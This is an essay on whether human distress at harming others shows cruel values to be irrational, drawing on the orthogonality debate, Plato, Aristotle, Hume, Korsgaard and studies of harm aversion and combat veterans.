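# Does human distress at cruelty show that cruel values are irrational?

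## What does the argument say, and what would it have to prove?

Moral philosophers have long asked whether a cruel person must also be unreasonable, and writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same about machines. One argument that cruelty is unreasonable starts from the fact that people often find it hard to hurt others, and many are distressed at having done it. This can seem to show that the wish to hurt conflicts with the rest of what a person wants. On this view, cruelty is a kind of incoherence, and a mind that reasoned well enough would lose it.

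In an invented case, a soldier shoots a man running at his checkpoint. He can do it because he has practised seeing targets instead of people, and afterwards he keeps the man's face out of his mind with work and drink. He thinks he was right to fire and would fire again. Eleven years later he still sleeps badly. He has what psychologists call harm aversion, a felt reluctance to hurt others or distress at having hurt them. He also relies on suppression, a deliberate or habitual effort that keeps a feeling from influencing thought or action.

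From cases like his, the argument runs in five steps:

1. People who harm others must suppress harm aversion, and they suffer for it.
2. Their suffering shows that harming conflicts with other things they value.
3. Such conflict is rational incoherence.
4. What is incoherent in humans is incoherent in any agent.
5. So no fully rational agent can keep cruel values.

This argument is a reconstruction from the work of different writers, none of whom is responsible for the whole. Some start from the unity a person needs in order to act at all, some from what it takes to understand another's pain, and some from what people would want after long reflection. None of these starting points depends on distress like the soldier's. The five-step version does appeal to distress, which makes it partly psychological and so open to evidence.

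### Wanting harm, not minding it, and using it

A cruel value, in the sense the conclusion requires, is a desire for another being's suffering for its own sake, not merely as a means or a side effect. The soldier is not cruel in this sense. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, similarly describes sadism as a genuine preference for more suffering, "at least under some conditions". *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay on risks of suffering on an enormous scale, also allows that the preference may depend on context. So someone who wants only the guilty, or only one old enemy, to suffer still has a cruel value if they want that suffering for its own sake.

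Callousness, unlike cruelty, means not caring whether others suffer. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, writes that sociopaths know their victims suffer and just don't care. The standard example in the AI literature is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns people into paperclips because they contain usable matter. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, remarks that such a machine would act without malice. It would achieve its goal just as well if its victims felt nothing.

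The soldier uses harm as a means, and he may care a great deal about the harm he does. One way to tell him apart from a callous person or a cruel one is to offer each of them the same result without the pain. If the running man had stopped and put up his hands, the soldier would have wanted nothing more from him. A callous person would accept the painless version if it were no more trouble. Someone with a cruel value would feel cheated, because they wanted the pain itself.

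Ordinary language blurs the distinction between wanting to cause pain and not minding it. Schein, who calls dictionary definitions a failure, reprints the Merriam-Webster entry for "cruel" in a book on cruelty. The entry covers both a disposition to inflict pain and a lack of humane feelings. Some of the science blurs the distinction too. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed replacing the word "evil" with "empathy erosion", as *Objections to Simon Baron-Cohen's The Science of Evil* recounts. Eroded empathy might explain why a person doesn't mind hurting someone, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would go to trouble and expense to do so.

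Most of the human evidence on distress after harming concerns people like the soldier, whose orders or work required the harm. Many of the worst acts on record were also done under orders or as part of a job. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, mentions people who organised the logistics of genocides because it was their job and they needed the money. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a forum essay, argues similarly that a dictator at the top of a small ruling clique has to crush rivals and buy off cronies to stay there, whatever he would personally like. A commenter on the essay replies that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others and would miss it. Both can be right about different people, so it is hard to infer motives from conduct.

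The soldier's distress is decent evidence that he does not want people to suffer, but it is little evidence about a mind that does. To close this gap between the argument's first step and its last, a defender would have to find harm aversion in people who hurt others for the sake of hurting them. On one respectable view of evil character, such people would have hardly any. According to *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, morality and the good move evil people little, not at all, or even perversely. If so, the people the conclusion is about are the least likely to feel conflicted.

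### Three senses of "incoherent"

Even for people who are torn, the argument has to show that sleeping badly is a sign of faulty reasoning. It relies on the word "incoherent" for this step, and that word can mean at least three things.

A state of mind is psychologically unstable if it is hard to maintain or tends to break down, whether or not it is logically consistent. For example, a trainee surgeon who fights nausea at every incision is in an unstable state.

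A person's preferences are formally coherent if they follow the rules of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea does not have coherent preferences.

A value is reflectively stable if its holder would keep it after learning more and thinking longer. A man's wish to see his neighbour ruined is not reflectively stable if he would lose it on learning that the neighbour had never wronged him. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposal for machine goals on a related idea. The machine would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him. The "CEV" in the essay about Putin is short for that title.

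None of these guarantees either of the others. The trainee surgeon may have orderly preferences and, on reflection, be glad she chose surgery. The tea drinker may never notice having circular preferences and may feel no distress. The resentful neighbour can be calm and consistent for as long as he stays misinformed.

Nothing in the soldier's story shows that his preferences are formally incoherent. He would most like nobody to attack. If someone does, he would rather shoot and have his unit live than hold fire and have them die. This ranking of three outcomes contains no loop, and his distress reflects how much worse he considers the second outcome than the first.

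The argument changes its meaning from step to step. The first step offers evidence of instability. The third describes the conflict as a fault of reason, which sounds like a formal failure. The conclusion, about which values a rational agent can *keep*, is a claim about reflective stability. Each step is plausible in its most natural sense, but the argument needs the same sense throughout.

If "incoherent" means "unstable" throughout the argument, then at most it follows that cruel people tend to suffer for their cruelty. That might be true, but it would not show that they have made an error. If it means formally incoherent, then how well cruel people sleep is the wrong kind of evidence, and there is a well-known counterexample. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Petersen cites, pointed out that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering in the world. Philosophers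 also disagree about whether every unresolved conflict is a fault. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, by which they mean inconsistent desire that a person leaves unresolved, is sometimes appropriate. And if humans in general lack coherent preferences, as the forum post *compelling villains and coherent values* maintains, then incoherence does not distinguish cruel people from anyone else.

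The reflective reading looks the most promising. Distress might be an early sign of what a person would conclude after thinking things through. But when a cruel wish conflicts with a kind feeling, a person could lose either one, so a defender would need a reason to expect the cruel wish to be the one that goes. The essay on Putin guesses that the vast majority of people would want a world of flourishing beings if they no longer needed to hold power and had time to grow wiser. It denies that all minds would end up there, and expects most animals and most AI systems to arrive somewhere quite different.

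### From people to any agent

That denial bears on the fourth step, the claim that what is incoherent in humans is incoherent in any agent. The claim is hardly controversial if it means that the same standards of coherence apply to every agent. If circular preferences are a fault in people, they are presumably a fault in other agents too. But an agent breaks a rule against inner conflict only if it has the conflict, and an agent with a cruel value and no harm aversion has nothing to suppress. A defender therefore has to explain why every rational agent would contain something that opposes cruelty.

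According to Petersen, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that simply seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world makes an agent ethical. Gibbard's Caligula was a reply to her. Alan Gewirth, in Armstrong's summary, argued that any agent who doesn't respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being is inconsistent.

Pearce argues instead that a mind that fully grasped what others feel would feel their pain as its own and could not wantonly hurt them. He grants that a machine without feelings might fill the world with bliss or misery and have no insight into either, so his claim covers only what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence (a mind far beyond ours that also grasps every subjective point of view). Much of his conclusion follows from that definition. One reader objected that people may understand others with the same machinery they use to model themselves,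 and that a superintelligence need not work that way.

Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals, because any goal of real complexity has too many details for programmers to write out in advance. The only standard available for learning them is overall coherence among its beliefs and aims. Coherent planning involves cooperating with one's later selves, and for software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor. Petersen extends the point backwards to the machine's designers, and from them to everyone else whose goals connect with theirs. He thinks a mind that tries to reconcile all those goals in order to settle its own is already reasoning ethically. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and admits that the argument might not apply to a machine with a simple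 goal that it did not have to learn.

Petersen was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His own examples are fairly harmless, such as an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, but the thesis also allows for an AI that cares only about causing pain. He accepts some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are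 likely to build.

The first three steps are about people, so they could all be true without contradicting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The fourth would turn a fact about human conflict into a limit on every agent. The conclusion would then contradict the thesis, so long as "rational" means good at getting what one wants. The argument would not have to show that all advanced minds end up with the same goals. Armstrong notes that it would be enough to show that no superintelligence of human design could have certain large categories of goals, and cruel values are surely a large category. But he also points out that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that a determined society with a million years and vast resources would fail every time it tried to build an efficient agent with the forbidden goal. That is hard to believe about cruelty in particular, since vengeful people already come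 close to what Armstrong calls an anti-agent, whose single aim is to thwart somebody else.

To seriously threaten the view that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, one would have to prove that an agent must have certain final goals before it can have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Showing that a very intelligent machine could answer moral questions correctly would not be enough, because it might do so without caring about the answers. In the case of cruelty, the argument would have to identify a skill that a mind could not acquire while it wanted others to suffer.

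A defender could fall back on a richer notion of rationality, one that includes sensitivity to good reasons as well as skill, but that would not contradict Bostrom. He grants that Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday may be a case of irrationality, but says the man could still be very intelligent. Petersen is less sure, and uses a character from the philosopher Sharon Street to explain why. Hortense has the same indifference to future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, unless she outwits her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the clinic. Street calls this Hortense "a person at war with herself", but went on to describe a version of the indifference that would be coherent.

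Hortense's conflict defeats her own plans, which is a failure of rationality even if rationality is only skill at reaching one's goals. If every cruel agent had to live as she does, that would weaken Bostrom's thesis. But the soldier does not. When he numbs himself, he is more like a patient who takes an anaesthetic than like Hortense with her thugs, because he expects distress and does what he can to bear it. The man who lies awake eleven years later would still have fired.

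## Who has held that cruel people are at war with themselves?

Hortense is at war with herself because she plans against her own later wishes. Philosophers have described wicked people in similar terms since the fourth century BC. Many of them thought that the wicked were unhappy and also that something had gone wrong with their reason, or even with their ability to act. But few of these philosophers wrote about cruelty in particular. Their villains are mostly greedy, lustful, dishonest or hungry for power, so their conclusions may not apply to someone with a cruel value.

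### Plato's tyrant

Plato, in *The Republic*, compares the soul to a city. Each has a part that ought to rule because it can think about the good of the whole, a part that fights for honour, and many appetites. In Book VIII he traces a decline from the well-run city to tyranny and matches each stage with a type of person. The tyrant starts as the people's champion and then has to get rid of anyone brave, clever or rich enough to threaten him.

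Book IX of Plato's *Republic* is about the man whose soul resembles a city ruled by a tyrant. Plato thinks that savage desires surface in sleep, when reason is inactive and the beastly part of the soul is ready for incest or murder. The tyrannical man does while awake what other people do only in dreams. Plato thinks he is even worse off if he comes to rule a real city, because he has more wants than anyone else and cannot satisfy them. He has to flatter the vilest people, is afraid all his life, and is the only man in the city who can never travel.

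Plato argues that tyrants are miserable, though a tyrant might answer that power is worth the misery. Plato also makes a claim about which part of the tyrant is in charge. *The Republic* compares his soul to a city under tyranny, where the best citizens live as slaves. The best elements of his soul are likewise slaves to a small ruling part that is "also the worst and maddest". He can still use reason to find money and hide what he has done, but it no longer determines what he considers worth having. So even if he satisfies a single craving, his soul taken as a whole is the least capable of doing what it desires.

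Plato prepares for this in Book I, where Socrates argues that injustice makes a person incapable of action "because he is not at unity with himself". He compares such a person to a gang of robbers, who can't carry out a robbery unless they treat one another fairly. Müller (2015) points out in *Aristotle on Vice* that Plato can reply to the apparent counterexample of a disciplined villain by saying that the man is less vicious insofar as he controls himself, and that his effectiveness doesn't come from his vice.

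This charge of disorder would stand even if the tyrant never felt remorse. But it depends on the idea that reason has aims of its own, which the tyrant's life frustrates. If reason is only skill at working out means to ends, as in Bostrom's use of "intelligence", then there is nothing disordered about reason serving a mad desire. Plato's portrait also fits cruel values badly. The tyrant kills to stay safe and robs because he always wants more. His disorder comes from having appetites without limit, but a cruel wish can be modest. Someone who wants one old enemy to suffer, and gets it, need not be insatiable or afraid.

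### Aristotle's two accounts of vice

Aristotle described bad people twice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the two descriptions aren't obviously consistent. Solis's *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle* translates the main passages and sets them side by side.

In Book VII Aristotle contrasts vice with *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A weak-willed man drinks too much although he thinks he shouldn't, and regrets it afterwards. An intemperate man drinks too much because he thinks it right to take whatever pleasure is at hand. He acts on choice, which for Aristotle involves "wish", a rational desire for what one thinks good. Aristotle compares the weak-willed man to a city that ignores its good laws, and the vicious man to a city that follows bad ones. He also says that weakness comes in fits, like epilepsy, while vice is chronic, like dropsy, and the vicious man is unaware of it. Aristotle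 calls the intemperate man incurable because he stands by his choice and has no regrets.

Annas (2023) draws the same contrast for cruelty. A person who acts cruelly without conflict or regret is vicious, while someone who experiences the act as a lapse from his own convictions and later regrets it is akratic. On this classification, people at war with themselves over their cruelty don't have the vice in its full form.

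In Book IX, chapter 4 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle argues that bad people can't be friends to themselves. He says they are in conflict with themselves because they have an appetite for one thing and a wish for another. They look for company because when they are alone they remember disturbing things they have done and foresee doing more. Some who have committed many terrible crimes come to hate life and kill themselves. He concludes that bad people are "full of regret".

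Neither passage covers the people Aristotle calls brutish. Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, points out that Book VII treats brutishness as a separate category, outside the limits of vice. Aristotle's examples include a woman who cut open pregnant women and devoured the fetuses. He puts such behaviour down to madness, illness or abuse in childhood. So he describes some of the most savage people he mentions neither as acting from settled choice nor as torn by regret.

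### How the interpreters deal with the conflict

In a passage that Müller quotes, Terence Irwin argues that a decision rests on wish, which belongs to the rational part of the soul. If the vicious person acts on decision, the rational part must be leading and the non-rational part must accept its guidance. Otherwise reason would only be finding ways to satisfy desires it had not chosen. On this view, the vicious person has the wrong ends but is no more divided than the virtuous person.

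Brickhouse (2003), in *Does Aristotle Have a Consistent Account of Vice?*, agrees that the intemperate pursue pleasure under the guidance of reason, as the most important good in life. He explains the regret in IX.4 by arguing that a person can act from choice at one time and be conflicted at another. For example, someone might set out to earn a great deal of money to spend on pleasure, but his appetites grow until he can't wait, the plan collapses, and he is sorry that he did not stick to it. Irwin explains the regret similarly in the notes to his translation.

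Regret of this kind would give little support to the argument against cruelty. Suppose a man hates his neighbour and plans to kill the neighbour's dogs one at a time, over several years, to watch him grieve. One night he loses patience and poisons them all. Afterwards he regrets his impatience, which was a mistake by his own standards, but no part of him sympathises with the neighbour.

The story has weaknesses as an account of Aristotle. Solis points out that the order could just as well be reversed, since a bad person might start out torn and then learn to plan. Roochnik and Solis both object that the people in IX.4, who can't bear their own memories and sometimes kill themselves, don't sound as if they wish they had been more methodical.

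Roochnik thinks the two accounts are inconsistent, but forgivably so, because the inconsistency reflects how decent people respond to someone who does terrible things calmly. They can hardly believe such a person exists, and they want him to break down and suffer as his victims did. Roochnik compares this to Homer's underworld, where the dead are shadows without bodies, yet Tantalus stands in water up to his chin, tormented by thirst. Homer's audience wants the villain to survive so that he can get what he deserves. Roochnik asks whether the vicious man really comes to hate himself, or whether "this is closer to a description of the way we would feel", and he doubts that decent people can ever know what motivates such a man.

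This is a problem for anyone who argues from the distress of people who harm others, because it suggests that people would believe in that distress whether or not it exists. The belief's popularity since Plato is therefore weak evidence for it, although a comforting belief can still be true.

Müller, by contrast, holds that all Aristotelian vice is conflicted. Part of his case depends on whether the Greek word for "always" in Book VII modifies "pursue" or "thinks." On the first reading, the intemperate man thinks that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand, which would be a principle. On the second, he thinks each time that he should pursue it, which need not be a principle. Müller prefers the second reading, partly because he thinks any hedonist would reject the principle in the first after a moment's reflection. On his account, the vicious person has no stable idea of the good. For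 example, a soldier throws away his shield because nothing matters to him except safety, and on another day he risks his life for an affair.

Such a person does not usually feel torn while he acts. He feels regret only later, and only if the pleasure turns out to be painful. Müller says explicitly that the vicious person does not regret the harm to others. So on his reading bad people do suffer, and their suffering accompanies a failure of reason, but we can't tell from it how much they care about their victims. Their fault is that they drift from one pleasure to the next, which many harmless people also do.

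Müller treats principled evildoers, such as religious extremists and power-hungry manipulators, as a separate case. He thinks they are the best fit for a type of person who has a perverted kind of self-control. They must act against natural feelings of affection, as Medea does when she tries to silence her love for her children before murdering them. This is the suppression that the argument starts from. Yet Müller thinks principled evildoers have one advantage over the merely vicious, because they guide their lives by a reasoned conception of the good. Their inner struggle therefore shows that they can hold to a plan, however terrible, so it is poor evidence that their reason has failed.

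Solis thinks Aristotle was describing incurable people in Book VII and curable people in IX.4, and that the test is whether they regret what they have done. He points to the chapter just before IX.4, where Aristotle says one should try to help a friend who has turned bad, rather than drop him, unless he is incurable. Plato drew a similar distinction in the *Phaedo*, where people who attacked their parents in a rage and regretted it for the rest of their lives count as curable.

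To explain why only some bad people have regrets, Solis distinguishes the beliefs and desires about the good that guide a person's actions from those that do not. He invents two men, Igor and Connor, who both live for pleasure. Igor has never come across anything better, and all his values, including those he does not act on, favor that life. Connor once spent time among people who frowned on excess, and he came to value moderation. His desire for moderation faded when he went home and no longer affects what he does, but he still has it. When he gets the pleasures he wants, he feels disgusted without knowing why.

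Connor is the best case in this debate for a defender of the argument. His distress shows that he values something his way of life violates. But he has that value because of a holiday, and he reasons no better than Igor. Solis calls Igor's outlook "entirely consistent", and Harry Frankfurt would call Igor wholehearted. If Connor wanted only consistency, the easiest way to get it would be to lose his one decent wish. A defender might answer that Igor is only ignorant, and that knowing more about other ways of living would unsettle him. Solis allows that a catastrophe might reform even an extremely bad person, but he treats this as an exception.

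Solis's reading of Aristotle seems better than Müller's. If the vicious merely chase what is pleasant at the moment, it is hard to see why they would think their conduct right, or why Aristotle would compare them to a city that keeps its bad laws. But Solis has to credit Aristotle with a distinction that Aristotle does not draw in either passage. The argument about cruelty does not depend on the scholars agreeing, because on none of these readings does every bad person feel regret for the victim's sake. And if Book VII describes vice accurately, then settled vice is free of conflict, and the argument's first step fails for the worst people.

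### Hume and the sensible knave

In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considers a man he calls a "sensible knave". The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but sees that he could sometimes cheat and add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably harming society. So he follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

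Hume admits that if someone thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. A man whose heart does not rebel at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. Instead, Hume describes the advantages honest people have over knaves. Honest people have inward peace of mind, can look back on their own conduct with satisfaction, and get to watch knaves overreach and ruin themselves. Hume thinks even a knave who is never found out has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

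All of this concerns happiness. Hume never claims that the knave contradicts himself or reasons badly from what he wants. Pigden argues in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that, without the rhetoric, Hume has no argument that would persuade the knave. Hume says peace of mind matters to "every honest man, who feels the importance of" it, so the appeal works on people who already care. Pigden adds that Jane Austen understood this better than Hume. Hume thought that vice might benefit someone only in matters of justice, by which he mostly meant property. Austen's Mr Elliot, in *Persuasion*, is ungrateful, grasping and two-faced without being a thief, and he does reasonably well out of it.

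Hume's knave wants money, so he is at most callous. Another passage is more relevant to cruelty. In it, Hume imagines someone who can redesign his own character and must decide which desires to build his happiness on. Hume grants that every passion gives satisfaction when it succeeds, in proportion to its strength, so a cruel passion would too. But benevolence is also pleasant to feel and to remember, and it wins other people's goodwill. That gives most people a good reason to choose benevolence. It would not persuade someone who enjoyed cruelty and enjoyed remembering it, and Hume does not mean it to show that such a person has made an error of logic.

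Hume did think that such a person would be very unusual. He held that everyone has at least a little benevolence, "some particle of the dove", mixed with the wolf and the serpent. If he was right, a cruel human being always has something in him that opposes his cruelty, however feebly. But Hume presents this as a fact about the human heart as it is presently made up, which is a much weaker thing than a requirement of reason. (Nietzsche and Freud later traced guilt to aggression turned inward, which is a less flattering account of what the rebelling heart is doing.)

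### Korsgaard on bad action, and Enoch's reply

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Christine Korsgaard (1999) takes up Plato's claim about unity but not his claim about misery. She begins with the difference between what a person does and what happens in her. When a craving moves someone's hand towards a bottle, the movement may be no more her doing than a sneeze. To be her action, it has to come from her as a whole, and she isn't a whole until she has a way to decide what to do when her desires conflict, just as a crowd can't pass a budget until it has a constitution that fixes whose decision counts. A person gives herself such a constitution by deliberating and choosing, and so makes herself one agent. Korsgaard argues that Plato's justice and Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow) are the principles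 that make this possible.

Korsgaard develops the idea in *Self-constitution* (2009), where she argues against what she calls particularistic willing, which is choosing for one occasion without implying anything about any other. She argues that someone who chose this way would be nothing more than whichever impulse was strongest, so there would be no person to do the choosing. An agent therefore needs a principle. A review of the book, *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, raises doubts about this argument, and cruelty suggests a possible reason for doubt. A man could live for decades by the principle "Make traitors suffer whenever you can", and turn down bribes and pleasures for its sake. Korsgaard therefore needs a further reason why only a moral principle can make a person a unified agent.

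On her view, a bad action is still an action, but a defective one, like a house that lets in the rain. It is defective because it fails to unify the agent, which is what actions are for. The defect does not depend on how the agent feels. A torturer who sleeps soundly has it as much as one who lies awake, so Aristotle's untroubled villain is not a counterexample to her view.

Korsgaard's view faces what philosophers call the problem of bad action. If a deed counts as someone's action only when it unifies her under the moral law, a cruel deed would seem not to be an action at all, and it is hard to blame people for what they did not do. In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, Pauer-Studer (2017) responds by distinguishing rules that constitute an activity, as the rules of chess do, from rules that only regulate an activity that could go on without them. Applying this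 distinction to the categorical imperative, she argues, leaves room for an autonomous agent to violate it. But then a cruel person may do wrong without being defective as an agent. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, objects that Korsgaard's theory cannot adequately account for evil. Gibbard's coherent Caligula raises a similar problem, because he seems to have all the unity he needs to act.

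In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) argues that Korsgaard's argument has a gap even if she is right that nobody counts as an agent without aiming to constitute herself. He imagines someone who doesn't mind whether he counts as an agent or whether his movements count as actions. This person would be happy to be a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without the aim of constituting itself. To answer him, Korsgaard would have to give him a reason to be an agent, and she cannot derive that reason from the definition of agency.

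Some defenders answer that anyone who asks for reasons is already an agent, so the shmagent cannot ask its question from outside agency. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies instead that the nature of agency could give agents binding reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides are wrong about where agency's standards get their authority, and so have overrated the objection.

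These replies may well succeed if an agent is anyone who weighs options and carries out plans. It would be very hard to opt out of agency in this thin sense, but the torturer doesn't want to, since he needs it to torture people. For the argument to count against him, agency has to involve a richer kind of unity that a person cannot have while wanting others to suffer. If Korsgaard means agency in this richer sense, the torturer can ask Enoch's question without giving up anything he cares about.

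## How much distress do people feel when they harm others?

The philosophers who described wicked people as divided against themselves had little evidence beyond history, drama and the people they knew. But their claim is partly about psychology, and psychologists have since collected relevant evidence. They have measured how reluctant ordinary people are to hurt someone in a laboratory, asked war veterans how killing had affected them, and tried to explain how people who find it hard to harm others do it anyway.

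### Pretend murders and real shocks

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), had people perform violent acts that they knew were fake. Participants hit a man's shin with a hammer (the man wore a plastic pipe under his trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a heavy replica pistol into the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Before each act, they spent a minute holding the hammer or the gun and thinking about what came next. A second group watched someone else perform these acts. A third performed harmless acts with similar movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf.

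The researchers measured how much people's small blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. In the minute beforehand, resistance to blood flow rose by an average of 75 units in people about to do the violent acts, 34 in people about to watch them and 29 in the harmless group. The gap between doing and watching is a little over half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. The researchers had to discard the bodily measurements of about a third of the 108 people who began the experiment.

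Everyone knew that the man was safe, so a belief that he would be hurt can't explain the result. Imagining his pain doesn't explain it well either, because the people watching could imagine it too. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the acts themselves, perhaps because they have learned to associate such acts with cries of pain. If so, some harm aversion is a reaction to the physical act more than to the victim's suffering. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb may not trigger this aversion, so a cruel person who harms others only in such ways might hardly ever feel it. The effect was also weaker in the participants' own reports than in their blood vessels. Those who had done the violent acts were in a worse mood than the harmless group, but no worse than those who had watched, and only one person refused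 outright.

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) measured how much money people would give up to prevent real pain. The experiment involved 80 pairs of adults (University of Oxford). One member of each pair made a series of choices, such as whether to take £10 with 7 electric shocks or £15 with 10. The chooser always kept the money, but the shocks were for the chooser in half of the choices and for the anonymous partner in the other half. The researchers then carried out one of the choices. Nobody else learned who had chosen what, so choosers had little reason to worry about their reputation. On average, they gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the stranger (Medical Xpress, 2014).

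This is good evidence that people care about a stranger's pain when nobody is watching, but also that they will inflict it for small sums. The average price was 40p, so a typical participant offered much more than that would let the stranger take the extra shock. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks. People chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37% when they were for themselves, so in both cases they took the money more often than not.

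Researchers in this line of work describe such choices with a simple formula. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, write it as

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money that comes with the more painful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is the person's harm aversion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher ΔV is, the more attractive the painful option. Someone with a κ of 0 considers only the money, and someone with a κ of 1 considers only the shocks. Most people are in between and weigh pain against money much as a shopper weighs quality against price. Crockett and colleagues found that people took longer to choose when the stranger would receive the shocks, which may be a sign of conflict, though not of disorderly preferences.

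The extra concern for strangers also depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues gave 80 people 240 choices each that traded money against painful shocks to themselves or a stranger. When the painful option earned more money, people spared the stranger more often than themselves, and who received the shocks accounted for about 17.5% of the relevant variation in their choices. When the painful option only reduced a loss, who received the shocks accounted for under 1%. People still cared about the stranger, but no more than about themselves. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* reports that people would give up money to spare someone else pain, but were unwilling to take pain so that someone else could benefit.

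It isn't clear that sympathy drives these choices. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a review of this research, discusses brain measurements which suggest that people value money less when they get it by hurting someone, rather than feeling more of the victim's pain. However, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) reports that dementia patients with less concern for others were also less averse to harming them. Their harm aversion was unrelated to executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. The sample was small, but this result counts slightly against the view that harm aversion comes from reasoning well.

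### Soldiers who killed

Nobody in these experiments did serious harm. *Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress in Combat Veterans* (MacNair, 2002) looked at people who had, using a US government survey of Vietnam veterans from the mid-1980s. Of the 1,638 combat veterans in the survey, 639 said they had killed someone, or thought they had, and 963 said they had not. The veterans also rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. The first group scored 93.4 on average and the second 71.9, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research.

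Atrocities explain only part of the greater distress among veterans who had killed. When MacNair left out those who said they had been directly involved in killing civilians or prisoners, the average score for those who had killed fell to 86.5, still 0.74 standard deviations above the average for those who had not. She also found a difference among people who had been present when civilians or prisoners came to harm. The 270 who took part averaged 105.6, while the 154 who only watched, and had never killed anyone, averaged 79.4. This is perhaps her most useful comparison, because watching is traumatic too.

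Soldiers who killed may have had more symptoms because they had also been in the worst of the fighting, so MacNair compared veterans who gave the same rating to the intensity of their combat. In heavy combat, symptom scores averaged about 101 for those who had killed and about 80 for those who had not. Veterans who had killed in light combat averaged about 86, which is higher than the average for those who had been in heavy combat without killing anyone. But the ratings are a crude measure of how much danger someone was in, because veterans made them from memory, on a four-point scale, more than a decade later. MacNair also notes that the causation might run the other way. PTSD can involve numbness and outbursts of rage, so soldiers who already had it may have been more likely to kill.

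The link was much weaker in a later war. Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms*, used health checks on 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq a few months earlier. 40% said they had killed someone or had reason to believe that someone had died because of what they did. Killing had a correlation of 0.21 with PTSD symptoms. But once the researchers accounted for whether soldiers had been wounded, seen dead bodies or watched someone die, killing had a standardised effect of only 0.07, compared with 0.26 for those three experiences together. MacNair's comparable figures were 0.30 for killing and 0.24 for the intensity of combat.

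Killing was also linked to somewhat more drinking and anger among the Iraq soldiers, and to 47% higher odds of relationship problems. It had no independent link with depression.

The Iraq study is probably the better guide to how much killing adds to the other horrors of war, because it asked about specific events. But it may understate this effect. A soldier who kills someone at close range usually also sees that person die, so adjusting for having seen a death may remove some of the effect of killing. The soldiers also answered an army questionnaire soon after coming home, and the trouble may last or appear later. UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009) reports that among 1,200 Vietnam veterans, those who had killed had more PTSD, more violent behaviour and more trouble with daily life even decades afterwards. *Killing in Combat May Be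 Independently Associated with Suicidal Ideation* (Maguen, Metzler and colleagues, 2012) examined suicidal thoughts, but it used the same Vietnam survey as MacNair, so it isn't a fully separate test.

People in other conflicts have reacted very differently. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* mentions professional torturers with symptoms of trauma, but also former combatants and child soldiers who had few. So people who kill often suffer later, though far from always, and the killing itself may contribute anywhere from a little to a lot to that suffering.

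### Moral injury

PTSD is an imperfect measure of distress over one's own actions. It is mainly a diagnosis for people who have faced death or serious injury, and *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* points out that its official criteria do not explicitly count harming or killing others as a qualifying trauma. Many clinicians therefore use a second term, moral injury, for the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that can follow an event that violated someone's deeply held moral beliefs. The event may be something the person did, but also something they saw or suffered.

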